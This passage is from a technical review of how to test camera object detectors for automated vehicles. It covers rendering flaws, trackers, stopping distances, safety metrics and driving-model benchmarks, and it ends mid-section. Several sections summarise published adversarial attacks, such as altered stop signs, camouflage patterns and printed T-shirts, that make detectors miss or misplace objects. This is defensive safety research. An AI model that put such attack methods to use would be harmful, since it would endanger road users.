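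*Gaussian Splatting is an Effective Data Generator for 3D Object Detection* (2025) uses splatting to produce training data for detectors. Good training results don't settle whether failures in rendered images also occur in camera images either, because a training set can still be useful when some of its images are flawed, whereas an adversarial search selects the flaws that confuse the detector.

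Rendered images can also be accurate in position but not in appearance. *BodyBridge* (2026), which generates images of pedestrians to train detectors, notes that raw simulator images have exactly the right body poses but look very different from KITTI photographs. Across its image generators, more accurate body poses correlated with better detectors, though the paper does not claim that one caused the other.

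Turning a car exposes surfaces that the camera may never have recorded. Suppose the ego vehicle drives past the parked car from the earlier example, whose rear is 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right. Its cameras record the parked car's rear and left side, but not its right side. If the search turns the car clockwise by more than about 7.5 degrees, the right side comes into view and the program has to invent it. Limiting the search to 5 degrees avoids this, but a search for badly parked cars needs turns of 10 to 20 degrees. The program can mirror the left side, which is reasonable for the bodywork but not for the light on it. Inserting a complete 3D model supplies the missing surfaces, but the car's lighting may then not match the street.

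Moving a car can also introduce errors by leaving its old shadow behind. If the car moves 25 centimetres to the side, a strip of road about 9 pixels wide is too dark or too bright. The strip lies next to the car, in the area the detector uses to place the edge of the box. The search could therefore select a harmless pose because the strip makes the detector fail.

Reflections are rendered incorrectly even when the car only turns. If a flat, shiny door turns by 5 degrees while the camera stays still, it reflects a part of the street 10 degrees away from what it reflected before. A model that stores the door's colour for each viewing direction moves the reflection by only 5 degrees, because it was trained on images from a camera moving past a stationary door. Some models give each point on a surface the same colour from every viewing direction. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues did this to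 keep their inserted objects consistent from all sides, which in effect paints any reflections onto the surface.

A tester can limit these errors by restricting the search to poses in which every visible surface of the car appears in the original recording. A program can identify these poses from the camera positions. Recording under an overcast sky would also help, because shadows are faint and reflections more even. For the remaining poses, the tester can replace the strip of road around the car with clean road from another frame and run the detector again. If it now finds the car, the old shadow or another flaw in the background probably caused the failure.

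## Does a wrong detection in one frame endanger the vehicle?

A single wrong detection rarely changes what an automated vehicle does, because its software combines many frames before braking or steering. The danger comes from errors that last until it is too late to brake, or that change steadily enough to look like movement. A static scene contains only one frame, so it cannot show how long an error would last.

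### From the box to the brakes

In a typical automated vehicle, the detector passes its boxes to a tracker, which links detections of the same object across frames. A prediction module estimates where each object will go next, the planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on the security of driving systems, describes this modular design as the norm in industry.

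The tracker compensates for most short detection errors. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's next position from its estimated position and speed, then corrects the prediction with the new detection. If the detector misses the object, the tracker keeps the prediction, which works well for a parked car because it doesn't move.

Each tracker also has rules for adding and removing objects. With the settings of Baidu Apollo, a widely used driving system, the tracker adds an object after four consecutive detections and deletes it after six consecutive misses. A false pedestrian that appears in only one frame therefore never reaches the planner. Another published tracker waits for 40 misses before deleting an object, or two seconds at 20 frames per second. The longer wait keeps track of real objects through longer gaps in detection, but it also keeps a false object for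 two seconds after its last detection.

Misplaced boxes are harder to filter out. If a box jumps 30 centimetres sideways between two frames, the car seems to be moving at 6 metres per second. The filter damps a single jump because the jump doesn't fit the car's earlier positions. A box that drifts by a few centimetres in every frame looks much more like a moving car.

The planner needs to react only to objects in or near the ego vehicle's path. In the earlier example, the parked car's left edge is 1.1 metres to the right of the camera. An ego vehicle 1.8 metres wide, with its camera in the middle, would pass the car with 20 centimetres to spare even if the detector missed it. The search then moved the car 25 centimetres to the left and turned it by 5 degrees. This puts the car's rear corner about 24 centimetres inside the ego vehicle's path, so failing to detect it could lead to a collision.

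A brief false alarm has little effect even if it triggers the brakes. Braking at 6 m/s² for one frame, or 0.05 seconds, slows the vehicle by about 1 km/h.

### How many frames does the detector have?

Suppose that a stationary car blocks the lane and the ego vehicle approaches at speed $v$. With a reaction time $t_r$ and a braking deceleration $a$, it needs a distance of

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

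to stop. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds uses up 6.9 metres. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 16.1 metres, for a total of 23. If the car first becomes visible at 40 metres, the vehicle can travel 17 metres before it has to start reacting. That takes 1.2 seconds, so the detector has about 24 frames in which to find the car.

If the detector misses the car in each of the 24 frames with a probability of 0.9, independently of the other frames, it misses the car in all of them with a probability of $0.9^{24} \approx 0.08$. It would therefore detect the car at least once in about 92% of approaches.

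| Speed | Stopping distance | Frames available from 40 m | Chance that all of them fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 10 m | 72 | 0.05% |
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 24 | 8% |
| 60 km/h | 31 m | 10 | 35% |
| 70 km/h | 41 m | None | The vehicle cannot stop in time |

These figures assume that one detection is enough to make the vehicle brake. If the tracker requires four detections in a row, and the detector finds the car in only 10% of frames, the vehicle would fail to register the car in about 99.8% of 24-frame approaches. Even if the detector finds the car in half of the frames, the tracker has a 45% chance of never adding it. The rule that filters out false pedestrians can therefore also filter out a real car that the detector finds only intermittently.

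The timing of the errors matters too. A few misses do no harm once the tracker has added the car, but they are more serious at the start, when the tracker has nothing to fill the gap with.

If the vehicle misses the deadline by a single frame, it is 0.7 metres short of the distance it needs to stop and hits the car at about 10 km/h. The impact speed rises to 23 km/h if it reacts five frames late and to 33 km/h if it reacts ten frames late. The vehicle might still avoid the collision by steering around the car.

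The deadline also affects how a tester should interpret a failing pose. At 50 km/h, a car 20 metres away is already inside the stopping distance. A miss there probably changes nothing if the detector found the car earlier, and if it never did, a correct box now comes too late to prevent the collision. At 30 km/h, the vehicle still has 10 metres to travel before it must react, so the missed frame is one of many in which a detection could still prevent the collision.

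### Why errors persist

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that frames are independent. A detector that fails on one frame will probably fail on the next, because little changes between them. The car keeps its heading and colour throughout the approach, and usually has the same background and light. The ego vehicle travels 0.7 metres between frames. With the camera from the earlier example, the rear of a car 40 metres away is about 32 pixels wide and grows by only half a pixel over that distance.

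The average failure rate does not measure how strongly errors are correlated between frames. Suppose again that the detector misses the car in 90% of all frames. If results are the same within each block of six frames but independent between blocks, the detector has four independent chances to find the car, and it misses all of them in $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of approaches. If results are the same throughout each approach, it misses the car in all 24 frames in 90% of approaches.

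The error may end as the vehicle approaches, because the car's appearance in the image changes. Between 40 and 23 metres, the rear grows from 32 pixels to 55. A failure that depends on the car's size in the image, or on exactly how its edges line up with the pixels, will probably disappear at some point. The viewing angle changes much less. If the middle of the car's rear is 2 metres to the right of the camera, its direction shifts from 2.9 to 5 degrees over the same stretch. A failure that depends on the angle between the car and the line of sight could easily last for all 24 frames.

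A tester can check whether an error lasts by rendering the vehicle's approach. With the car fixed in the failing pose, moving the virtual camera from 40 to 23 metres away in steps of 0.7 metres takes about 25 images. The longest run of misses and its distance from the car indicate the danger better than the lowest confidence in any one image. Repeating this for the earlier grid of 121 poses takes about 3,000 images, which a fast renderer can produce in minutes. Jain and colleagues tested single images, so their experiment doesn't show how long SqueezeDet's errors would have lasted.

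### Stop signs in a closed-loop test

Most evidence about how detection errors affect driving comes from attacks that alter an object's surface. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested three published attacks designed to stop detectors from finding stop signs. They printed altered signs at full size and filmed them along a road at distances from 45 metres down to 4. For each of nine distance ranges, they used at least 400 video frames to measure how often four detectors found the sign.

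They then ran a closed-loop test in a simulator, meaning that the vehicle's braking affected what it encountered next. The simulated vehicle had a tracker, the planner from Baidu Apollo and standard controllers. In each frame, the program deleted the detection of the sign with the probability measured on the real road. The vehicle made ten runs at each of three speeds (25, 30 and 35 mph) for every combination of attack and detector.

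The vehicle never drove past the stop line, although the strongest attack had an average miss rate of 71%. For the other combinations, the rate ranged from 5% to 53%. The attacks worked best at long range, and the detectors usually found the sign again before the vehicle had to brake. In one example at 30 mph, the braking distance was about 15 metres, and the detector found the altered sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

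The 71% figure makes the contrast look larger than it is. It comes from YOLOv2, an older detector that did not find even an ordinary stop sign more than 20 metres away. Its average miss rate for the ordinary sign over the same nine ranges was 66%, so the attack added only about 5 points. Nearly all the additional misses occurred within 10 metres of the sign, when the vehicle should already have been tracking it.

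The simulation may also have made the attacks look too weak, because it deleted detections independently. If the detector misses 10% of frames at random, the chance of missing six particular frames in a row is about one in a million. On the road, the same misses could have come in one long block, which might have made the tracker drop the sign. Replaying the detector's results in their original order would have preserved any such blocks.

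When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the whole driving system, the vehicle ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average. Their finding about the earlier designs therefore does not show that the tracker and planner protect the vehicle in general.

Even the original attacks sometimes worked under other conditions. Against YOLOv5 at 35 mph, one of them had no effect when the vehicle could brake at 6 m/s², but at 3.4 m/s² the vehicle ran the sign in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker. Gentler braking increases the braking distance from 20 metres to 36, so the vehicle has to detect the sign from farther away, where the attack was much more effective.

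In a separate test, the original attack led to collisions with a pedestrian wearing an altered T-shirt in about 47% of runs. The rate ranged from 0% for two detectors at 25 mph to 100% for YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph. The published comparison includes no pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so some of the collisions may reflect the detectors' limited range. Still, the result shows that the absence of stop-sign violations doesn't extend to every object.

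Shen and colleagues also ran stop-sign attacks in a simulator, with 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the detector and for the whole vehicle often contradicted each other. Few studies make this comparison. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) filtered 9,748 search results by venue and relevance, then based *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* on 21 papers. All 21 concern deliberate attacks, not unintended hazards such as a badly parked car.

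### Errors that a tracker passes on

An error that makes an object disappear has to outlast the tracker's memory. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, found that attacks aimed only at the detector must succeed in more than 98% of frames to affect tracking. The reason is that even an occasional detection resets the tracker's count of misses. If misses are independent, the chance that a tracker drops an object over a given stretch of frames is as follows:

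| Share of frames missed | Tracker that deletes after 6 misses | Tracker that deletes after 40 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | Practically 0 |
| 90% | 53% | 1.5% |
| 98% | 89% | 45% |

The 98% requirement therefore depends on how long the tracker keeps an undetected object. If that time is short, a much weaker attack could make the detector miss the object for long enough that the tracker deletes it. The requirement would also be lower if errors were correlated across frames.

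Jia and colleagues then attacked the tracker by changing where the detector placed its boxes. On recorded drives from the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset, this attack succeeded in nearly 100% of cases when it affected three frames on average. Attacks that only tried to make the detector fail succeeded in at most 25%. A few misplaced boxes can therefore damage a track more than a few missing ones. The experiment measured tracking errors on recorded video, so it does not show how often a vehicle would have crashed.

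In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended this idea to errors that grow as the viewing angle changes. They rendered a computed camouflage pattern onto cars in nuScenes recordings. The pattern never changes, but the camera records it from a slightly different angle in each frame, and the detector's 3D box moves further from the car's true position. In the main experiment, with three detectors and 120 scenarios, the average displacement was 12 centimetres in the first frame, 29 in the second and 52 in the third.

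This can cause the tracker and the prediction module to register a car pulling into the ego vehicle's lane. The planner braked hard (at least 3 m/s²) in 55% of cases with one set of tracking, prediction and planning software and in 62% with another. The highest published rate, 87.5%, comes from only eight scenarios, the same eight for which the pattern had been computed.

The growing displacement explains most of the hard braking, but some of it probably had other causes. With the full attack, the vehicle braked hard in 58% and 65% of cases. Without the term that pushes the box sideways, the final displacement was only 12 centimetres, but the vehicle still braked hard in 16% and 23% of cases with the same detector.

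The camouflage also worked poorly on detectors it did not target, with a final displacement of at most 13 centimetres. This resembles the weak transfer from SqueezeDet to YOLOv3 in the pose experiment. Ju and colleagues used recorded drives, so braking could not change the later images. They also did not paint a real car.

Their result matters for pose because changes in viewpoint don't always help the detector recover. An ordinary car's box may also drift as the ego vehicle approaches, especially if the car stands at an unusual angle. A tester who renders the approach to a failing pose should therefore record the box's position in every frame as well as whether the detector found the car. A drift towards the ego lane would probably cause unnecessary braking, which can lead to a rear-end collision. A drift away from the lane could make a car that blocks it seem out of the way.

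*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tested false stop signs in the CARLA simulator. Pedestrians wore T-shirts with a flower picture that the researchers had altered so that a driving program would detect a stop sign. The vehicle never stopped because of the false sign when there was one pedestrian or when two pedestrians stood still. When two walked alongside the vehicle and stayed in its view, it stopped in 5 of 10 runs.

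The altered picture may have contributed little. The unaltered flower caused stops in 3 of 10 runs, and plain T-shirts in 1 of 10. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance. The difference between standing and walking is much clearer. Across all seven types of clothing, the two pedestrians caused 19 stops in 70 runs when they walked and none in 70 when they stood still.

The researchers suggest that walking kept the picture in view for longer and produced a steady series of signals to slow down. But the driving program did not report more stop signs when the pedestrians walked. With both halves of the altered picture, it averaged 22 per run, compared with 26 when they stood still. The timing of the reports may matter more than their number, since early reports slow the vehicle before it reaches the junction. The program also reported far fewer pedestrians when they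 walked, which could also have affected its decision.

### Accurate detection and safe driving

If the effect of an error depends on its timing and location, a detector's average precision should be a poor guide to safety. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) tested this with Stereo R-CNN and DSGN, two detectors that estimate 3D boxes from a pair of cameras. One kind of attack added faint noise to the whole image, which led to inaccurate boxes around real objects and boxes where there was nothing. The other added a visible patch, which produced false boxes around the patch but had little effect on the detection of objects elsewhere.

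The study evaluated driving as well as detection. In *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, Zhang (2022) concludes that an attack's effects on detector precision and on driving safety are decoupled, so a large drop in precision does not necessarily make driving much more dangerous, and a small drop doesn't guarantee safety.

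One detector might miss every parked car on the far side of the road, while another misses only the car directly ahead, for two seconds. The second detector makes many fewer errors but is far more likely to cause a collision.

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for detection errors that cause a collision. They edited the list of vehicles that the tracker receives, without using images. Their program could shift, rotate or remove a vehicle's detection in individual frames. It first found a vehicle whose disappearance caused a collision, then narrowed down how long the vehicle had to be missing. Finally, it restored as many detections as possible while still producing the collision.

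The experiments covered two planners in five simulated traffic situations. The tracker accepted an object after a single detection and kept it for one second without another detection. The table shows the errors left after a search that penalised long gaps.

| Situation | Missed detections | Average position error | Average heading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning left across traffic | 1 of 384 | 12 cm | 3° |
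| Overtaking a parked vehicle | 2 of 341 | 21 cm | 3° |
| Turning right | 6 of 813 | 14 cm | 1° |
| Following a vehicle that overtakes another | 35 of 709 | 5 cm | 1° |
| Following a vehicle in the lane | 63 of 473 | 55 cm | 3° |

All of these errors led to a collision. In the first three situations, the detections were more than 99% complete, and the average errors were at most 21 centimetres in position and about 3 degrees in heading. Most of the error sequences found in the study scored better on the nuScenes dataset's detection metric than 99% of the results that BEVFusion, a strong 3D detector, achieved on real recordings. The errors were concentrated in the moments when the ego vehicle was close to the vehicle it hit. Some came in clusters that pulled the tracker's estimate in one direction, much as the camouflage does.

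Such sequences may be very rare. Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues adjusted the system until it survived 100 random samples of typical detector errors in each situation. When they added random changes to the harmful sequences, most of the collisions soon disappeared, although the detection scores stayed high. So a small difference in timing or position often makes the errors harmless.

However, the 100 random samples are too few to rule out a collision rate that would matter to a fleet. If no collision occurs in 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. This test would almost certainly miss a rate of one in 10,000, but a fleet that makes thousands of left turns a day would have such collisions regularly.

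The planner experiment weakens the argument that a pose in a static scene is harmless because recall stays at 100%. Jain and colleagues' search hardly reduced recall but greatly reduced mAP, so it must have changed the boxes or their confidence scores, and a planner might be sensitive to some of those changes. But Sadeghi and colleagues chose the errors without checking whether any real arrangement of cars would make a detector produce them. A pose search would have to find a car that causes the right errors in the right order during an approach, which is much harder than making a detector fail in one image.

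### Driving models without a separate detector

Some newer driving models take camera images and directly output a path for the next few seconds. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) build on language models that can also process images, and world-action models build on video generators. These models have no list of boxes for a tracker to correct, so a tester has to check the planned path to see whether the model reacted to a car.

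In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) did this for four VLAs and two world-action models. They inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into recorded street scenes. They placed the object on the path the ego vehicle had actually driven, where the vehicle would be 0.5 to 2 seconds later. The edited images differed from the originals only in the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any systematic change in the planned path had to come from the object.

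The benchmark uses 3,228 scenes from the NAVSIM dataset and 1,045 from an Nvidia dataset, with speeds between 5 and 40 km/h. To measure how each model reacted to the object, the researchers also checked whether the path it had planned for the original scene would hit the object. The table covers objects 2 seconds ahead and shows how many more paths were safe when the model could use the edited image.

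| Model and dataset | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, Nvidia | +35.1 points | +35.7 | +25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2, Nvidia | +34.1 | +15.9 | +25.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NAVSIM | +8.7 | +17.6 | +28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2, NAVSIM | +8.4 | +12.3 | +22.4 |
| AutoVLA, NAVSIM | +0.9 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| ReCogDrive, NAVSIM | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| DriveWAM, NAVSIM | +0.1 | +2.1 | +5.6 |
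| SimWAM, NAVSIM | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.3 |

Even in the best case, when Alpamayo 1.5 reacted to a standing pedestrian, 62% of the planned paths were unsafe. The two Alpamayo models were at a disadvantage on NAVSIM because its camera set-up differs from the one they were trained on. The other four models were trained on NAVSIM, and when they failed to avoid a collision, they reduced the impact speed by less than 2 km/h. Excluding scenes where even hard braking could not have prevented a collision barely changed the results.

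An ordinary object detector found the objects in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images, so they were not hard to detect. In most scenes with an inserted pedestrian, the Alpamayo models wrote that they should slow down or stop because of the pedestrian, then planned a path that didn't brake enough. For stationary cars, however, Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only 33% of cases, and Alpamayo 2 in 24%, which suggests that they tend to treat a vehicle ahead as moving.

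*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. The model's internal representation of the image and its written reasoning both contained information about the hazard, but this information had little effect on how hard the model braked. Adding the missing constraint while the model generated its path, without retraining it, reduced the share of paths that ran into the obstacle's footprint from 58.1% to 14.5%. In a closed-loop test, where the model could replan as it drove, there were no collisions. The model could therefore produce a safe path, but it did not reliably brake in response to the hazard.

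A small amount of training can also improve the reaction. Theodoridis and colleagues trained ReCogDrive's path generator on edited scenes, including some in which the object stood safely beside the road. The gain in safe paths, averaged over all distances and objects, rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points, while the model's score for ordinary driving fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. With real stationary vehicles, its paths were safe in 54.2% of cases, up from 6.8%, so it had learned more than to brake for signs of image editing.

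The ordinary driving score was a poor guide to these reactions. Over ReCogDrive's original training stages, that score rose from 84.1 to 90.8, but at speeds below 20 km/h, the gain in safe paths for a stationary car fell from 10.4 to 3.3 points. Ordinary recordings contain few emergencies, so a model can improve on them while becoming worse at emergency braking.

All these figures come from paths that the models planned at a single moment. A real vehicle would plan again a fraction of a second later, and might brake harder as it got closer. The benchmark cannot measure this because the recorded images do not change with the model's decisions. It also mainly covers three types of object, and the inserted objects are not fully photorealistic.

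A wrong interpretation of one frame may matter more in some of these models than in a system with a tracker. ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM receive only the current image from the front camera, so they cannot use earlier frames to correct the mistake. They make a new plan from each image, which limits the effect of a brief error. But a car's pose could lead to the same wrong plan in every frame, and these models have no tracker to keep a record of the car.

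To search for poses that mislead such a model, a tester would have to replace the detector's confidence with a measure of the planned path. The tester could compare the paths planned with and without the car in the scene, and look for poses in which the car blocks the lane but the two paths are nearly the same. The image pairs in *ReactBench-AD* allow this comparison. The search should also include the same scene with the car in an ordinary pose. If the model doesn't brake for that one either, the problem is its general lack of reaction, and the unusual pose has little to do with it.

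## How can the safety relevance of a single-frame failure be scored?

An ego vehicle is driving at 50 km/h. In one image, its detector misses a car parked off the road 60 metres away. In another, it misses a car that has stopped in the lane 25 metres ahead. Both misses lower recall by the same amount, but only the second can cause a crash. At this speed, the vehicle would reach the stopped car in 1.8 seconds, and it has to brake at about 3.9 m/s² to avoid it.

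Researchers have proposed several scores that rate the second miss as worse. Most of them need information that a static scene doesn't contain, especially speeds. A severity score also covers only part of the risk, because risk also depends on how often such a scene occurs on the road.

### Time, distance and braking

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it closes. Ding and colleagues give the formula for a vehicle $F$ that follows a vehicle $L$:

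$$\text{TTC} = \frac{x_L - x_F - \ell_L}{v_F - v_L}, \qquad v_F > v_L .$$

Here $x$ is the position of each vehicle's front, $v$ is its speed, and $\ell_L$ is the length of the vehicle ahead. TTC is undefined if the follower isn't faster than the vehicle ahead.

The required deceleration is the constant braking that brings the closing speed $\Delta v = v_F - v_L$ to zero just before the gap $d$ is used up. During the reaction time $t_r$ the gap shrinks by $\Delta v\,t_r$, so

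$$a_{req} = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(d - \Delta v\,t_r)} .$$

To avoid hitting the stopped car 25 metres ahead, the vehicle must brake at 3.9 m/s² if it reacts instantly and at 5.3 m/s² if it takes half a second to react. The earlier stopping distance of 23 metres at 50 km/h also implies that it can stop in time, with 2 metres to spare.

These formulas do not include sideways position. For the car parked off the road, they give a TTC of 4.3 seconds, even though the ego vehicle would never hit it. A tester therefore has to check first whether the car is in the ego vehicle's path.

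The larger problem is that a static image shows the gap between the vehicles but not their speeds, so every row in this table could apply to the same image of a car 25 metres ahead.

| Ego vehicle | Car ahead | Time to collision | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | Stopped | 3.0 s | 1.7 m/s² |
| 50 km/h | Stopped | 1.8 s | 5.3 m/s² |
| 70 km/h | Stopped | 1.3 s | 12.4 m/s², more than the tyres can provide |
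| 50 km/h | 40 km/h | 9.0 s | 0.2 m/s² |
| 50 km/h | 50 km/h | None | None |

Even the scene in the last row may be dangerous, although TTC was undefined when the image was taken. If the car ahead starts to brake at 6 m/s², the ego vehicle has to brake at about 2.8 m/s².

A moving ego vehicle measures its own speed and can estimate the other car's speed from several frames or from radar. In a static scene, the tester has to supply both speeds. One solution is to report the speed at which the failure becomes critical. With a half-second reaction time and braking at 6 m/s², the vehicle can stop within 25 metres from speeds up to about 52 km/h. Above that speed, it could not stop within that distance even if it detected the car correctly in this frame.

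### Braking and steering effort

In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) score missed objects and false alarms separately. For a missed object, they compute the required deceleration, allowing for the object's acceleration, in each frame where the detector misses it, and keep the highest value. They call the error safe below 2 m/s², critical from 4 m/s², and imminent above 6 m/s².

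With the reaction time of 0.3 seconds, stopping for the car 25 metres ahead requires a deceleration of 4.6 m/s², which is rated critical. With an instant reaction, it requires 3.9 m/s², which is rated only moderate. The range is also measured to the centre of the object, so the rear of the stopped car is about 2.3 metres closer than 25 metres. Stopping behind it therefore takes 5.2 m/s² with the 0.3-second reaction time. Scores should be compared only when they use the same reaction time and measure range to the same point on the object.

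For a false alarm, the score is the average unnecessary deceleration multiplied by how long the alarm lasts. In one recording, a false object about 20 metres ahead lasted for 19 seconds. The required braking never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but the score reached 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h of lost speed. The score isn't always a real loss of speed, because a real vehicle would have stopped long before losing the 200 m/s scored by the worst false alarm in the study. A static scene has no duration, so a tester has to assume one to calculate this score.

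A third score gives the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object:

$$a_\perp = \frac{2\,\Delta y}{(t_{coll}-t_r)^2},$$

where $\Delta y$ is the sideways distance that the vehicle still has to cover and $t_{coll}$ is the time until the collision. To pass a car of its own width with half a metre of clearance, the ego vehicle has to move 2.3 metres to the side. With 1.8 seconds to the collision, that takes 2.0 m/s², less than half the deceleration required for braking. The formula doesn't check whether the neighbouring lane is free.

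Kaul and colleagues applied the scores to three detection systems on two sets of recorded drives, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the critical thresholds. The remaining errors are less alarming than they look, because the test for a possible collision ignores lanes. It counts a collision as possible whenever the two vehicles could meet if both accelerated or steered within certain limits, which was true for 98% of the missed objects.

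On nuScenes, the three systems missed 10,671 cars for at least one frame, and 2,379 of these misses were critical. Kaul and colleagues found that roughly 90% of the critical misses were off the ego vehicle's path, with a median sideways distance of more than 20 metres. The remaining critical misses, which were in its path, involved about 240 cars, or 2% of all those missed. They recommend using the scores to choose which errors to examine more closely, and explicitly not to certify that a system is safe.

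They also found that some errors count as critical by required braking but not by TTC. Of the missed objects that required braking harder than 3 m/s², 42% never had a TTC below two seconds. Vehicles that were braking must account for part of this gap. But most of the critical misses were off the path, so it's unclear how many of these objects mattered.

### Safety zones

A simpler approach defines a zone of the road where a missed detection matters. *Safe Perception* (2022) excludes objects that are far away or driving off quickly, because the vehicle can't hit them soon. Within the zone, the system has to detect at least the closest object in every lane, but the bounding box doesn't need to be accurate.

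The length of such a zone follows from vehicle dynamics. If both vehicles brake, the ego vehicle needs a gap of at least

$$d_{zone} = v_F\,t_r + \frac{v_F^2}{2a_F} - \frac{v_L^2}{2a_L},$$

its own stopping distance minus the braking distance of the car ahead. At 50 km/h, with 6 m/s² for both vehicles, the zone is 23 metres long for a stopped car and 12.7 metres for one travelling at 40 km/h.

The stopped car from the example is 25 metres away, so this zone would exclude it, which makes a hard boundary risky. If the tracker requires four detections before it adds an object, the vehicle travels up to another 2.8 metres, which extends the zone to 25.8 metres and includes the car. The zone must be even longer for a detector that tends to fail for many frames in a row.

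More recent scores use more than distance. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger et al., 2025) combines an object's speed, orientation, distance and size with the damage a collision could cause. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) leaves out hidden objects and accounts for how much clearance the vehicle needs. *EPSM* (2025) scores object detection and lane detection together, since a car's position matters only in relation to the lanes.

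### Boxes that are too far away

A detector can also find a car but place its box badly. If the box for a 4.5-metre car is shifted 2 metres along the road, the IoU seen from above is 0.38 whether the box is too near or too far. But the vehicle brakes early in the first case and late in the second.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, describe a score that treats the two cases differently. It multiplies two numbers. One is the share of the real car's area in the image that the predicted box covers. The other compares distances at three points, the corner closest to the ego vehicle and the outermost visible corners on the left and right:

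$$\text{ADR} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{3} \min\!\Big(1, \frac{d_i^{\,true}}{d_i^{\,predicted}}\Big)\right)^{1/3}.$$

The paper prints "max" instead of "min", but a maximum would never penalise a box for being too far away, which contradicts the accompanying text. With the minimum, a box placed 2 metres too far from a car 25 metres ahead gets a distance ratio of $25/27 = 0.93$. The box also covers only about 86% of the car in the image, which lowers the score to 0.79. A box 2 metres too near gets the full score of 1.

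On its own, this score would reward a detector that places every box too close. Liao and colleagues therefore average it with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which consists half of mAP and half of errors in properties such as position, size, heading and speed. In an earlier simulation study, they measured how closely various scores tracked the collision rates of vehicles using different detectors:

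| Score | Correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.70 |
| NDS | 0.81 |
| Coverage and distance score | 0.81 |
| Average of NDS and the coverage and distance score | 0.93 |

Few proposed scores have been tested this way, so the result is a good reason to prefer the combined score for choosing between detectors. But the test compares whole detectors, so it does not show that the score identifies which images are dangerous. The decoupling that Zhang found suggests that attacks may also weaken the relationship.

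For training, Liao and colleagues use a related measure that gives more weight to the part of a car closest to the ego vehicle. When they added it to the training of SparseDrive, a model that plans a path from sensor data, the collision rate fell by nearly 30%.

### Comparing two plans

A planner already combines distance, speed and position, so a tester can use it to score an error. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, run a planner twice, once with the detector's boxes and once with the correct ones, and measure how much the plan changes. Their planner is a neural network that outputs a probability for each place where the ego vehicle might be at each moment over the next few seconds. With $o^*$ for the correct boxes and $o$ for the detected ones, the score is

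$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\,\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o)\big), \qquad D_{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} .$$

The divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it grows as they move apart.

In an invented example, a planner can only stop or drive on. It gives stopping a probability of 0.9 with the correct box for the stopped car and 0.1 without it, so the divergence is $0.9\ln 9 + 0.1\ln\frac19 \approx 1.76$. If failing to detect the car off the road changes the probability of stopping only from 0.10 to 0.11, the divergence is about 0.0005.

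Philion and colleagues trained the planner on 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes. They did not specify which objects matter, but the score penalised missing a close or fast vehicle more than missing a distant or slow one. NDS stayed almost the same in that test.

People also compared pairs of faulty detections on which the two scores disagreed and chose the more dangerous one. Their choice matched PKL in 79% of 730 responses. This result covers only cases where the scores disagreed, and the comments suggest that some participants didn't fully understand the task.

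PKL needs a map and two seconds of detections. For a static scene, the tester could repeat the boxes at all five time steps in the planner's input, but every car would then look parked. The calculation also assumes that other road users don't react to the ego vehicle during the next few seconds.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, object that PKL depends on one particular neural planner, so a worse score may be the fault of either the detector or the planner. They instead use a cost function, which rates how good a path is without prescribing how to find it. The function adds up penalties for leaving the lane, steering or accelerating hard, and coming close to other road users, with weights learned from human driving.

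The gradient of this cost with respect to a road user's position shows how much a small error in that position would matter. An existing error measure $M_a$ for each road user $a$ can then be weighted:

$$\text{Weighted error} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal A} f(a, |\nabla c|)\,M_a .$$

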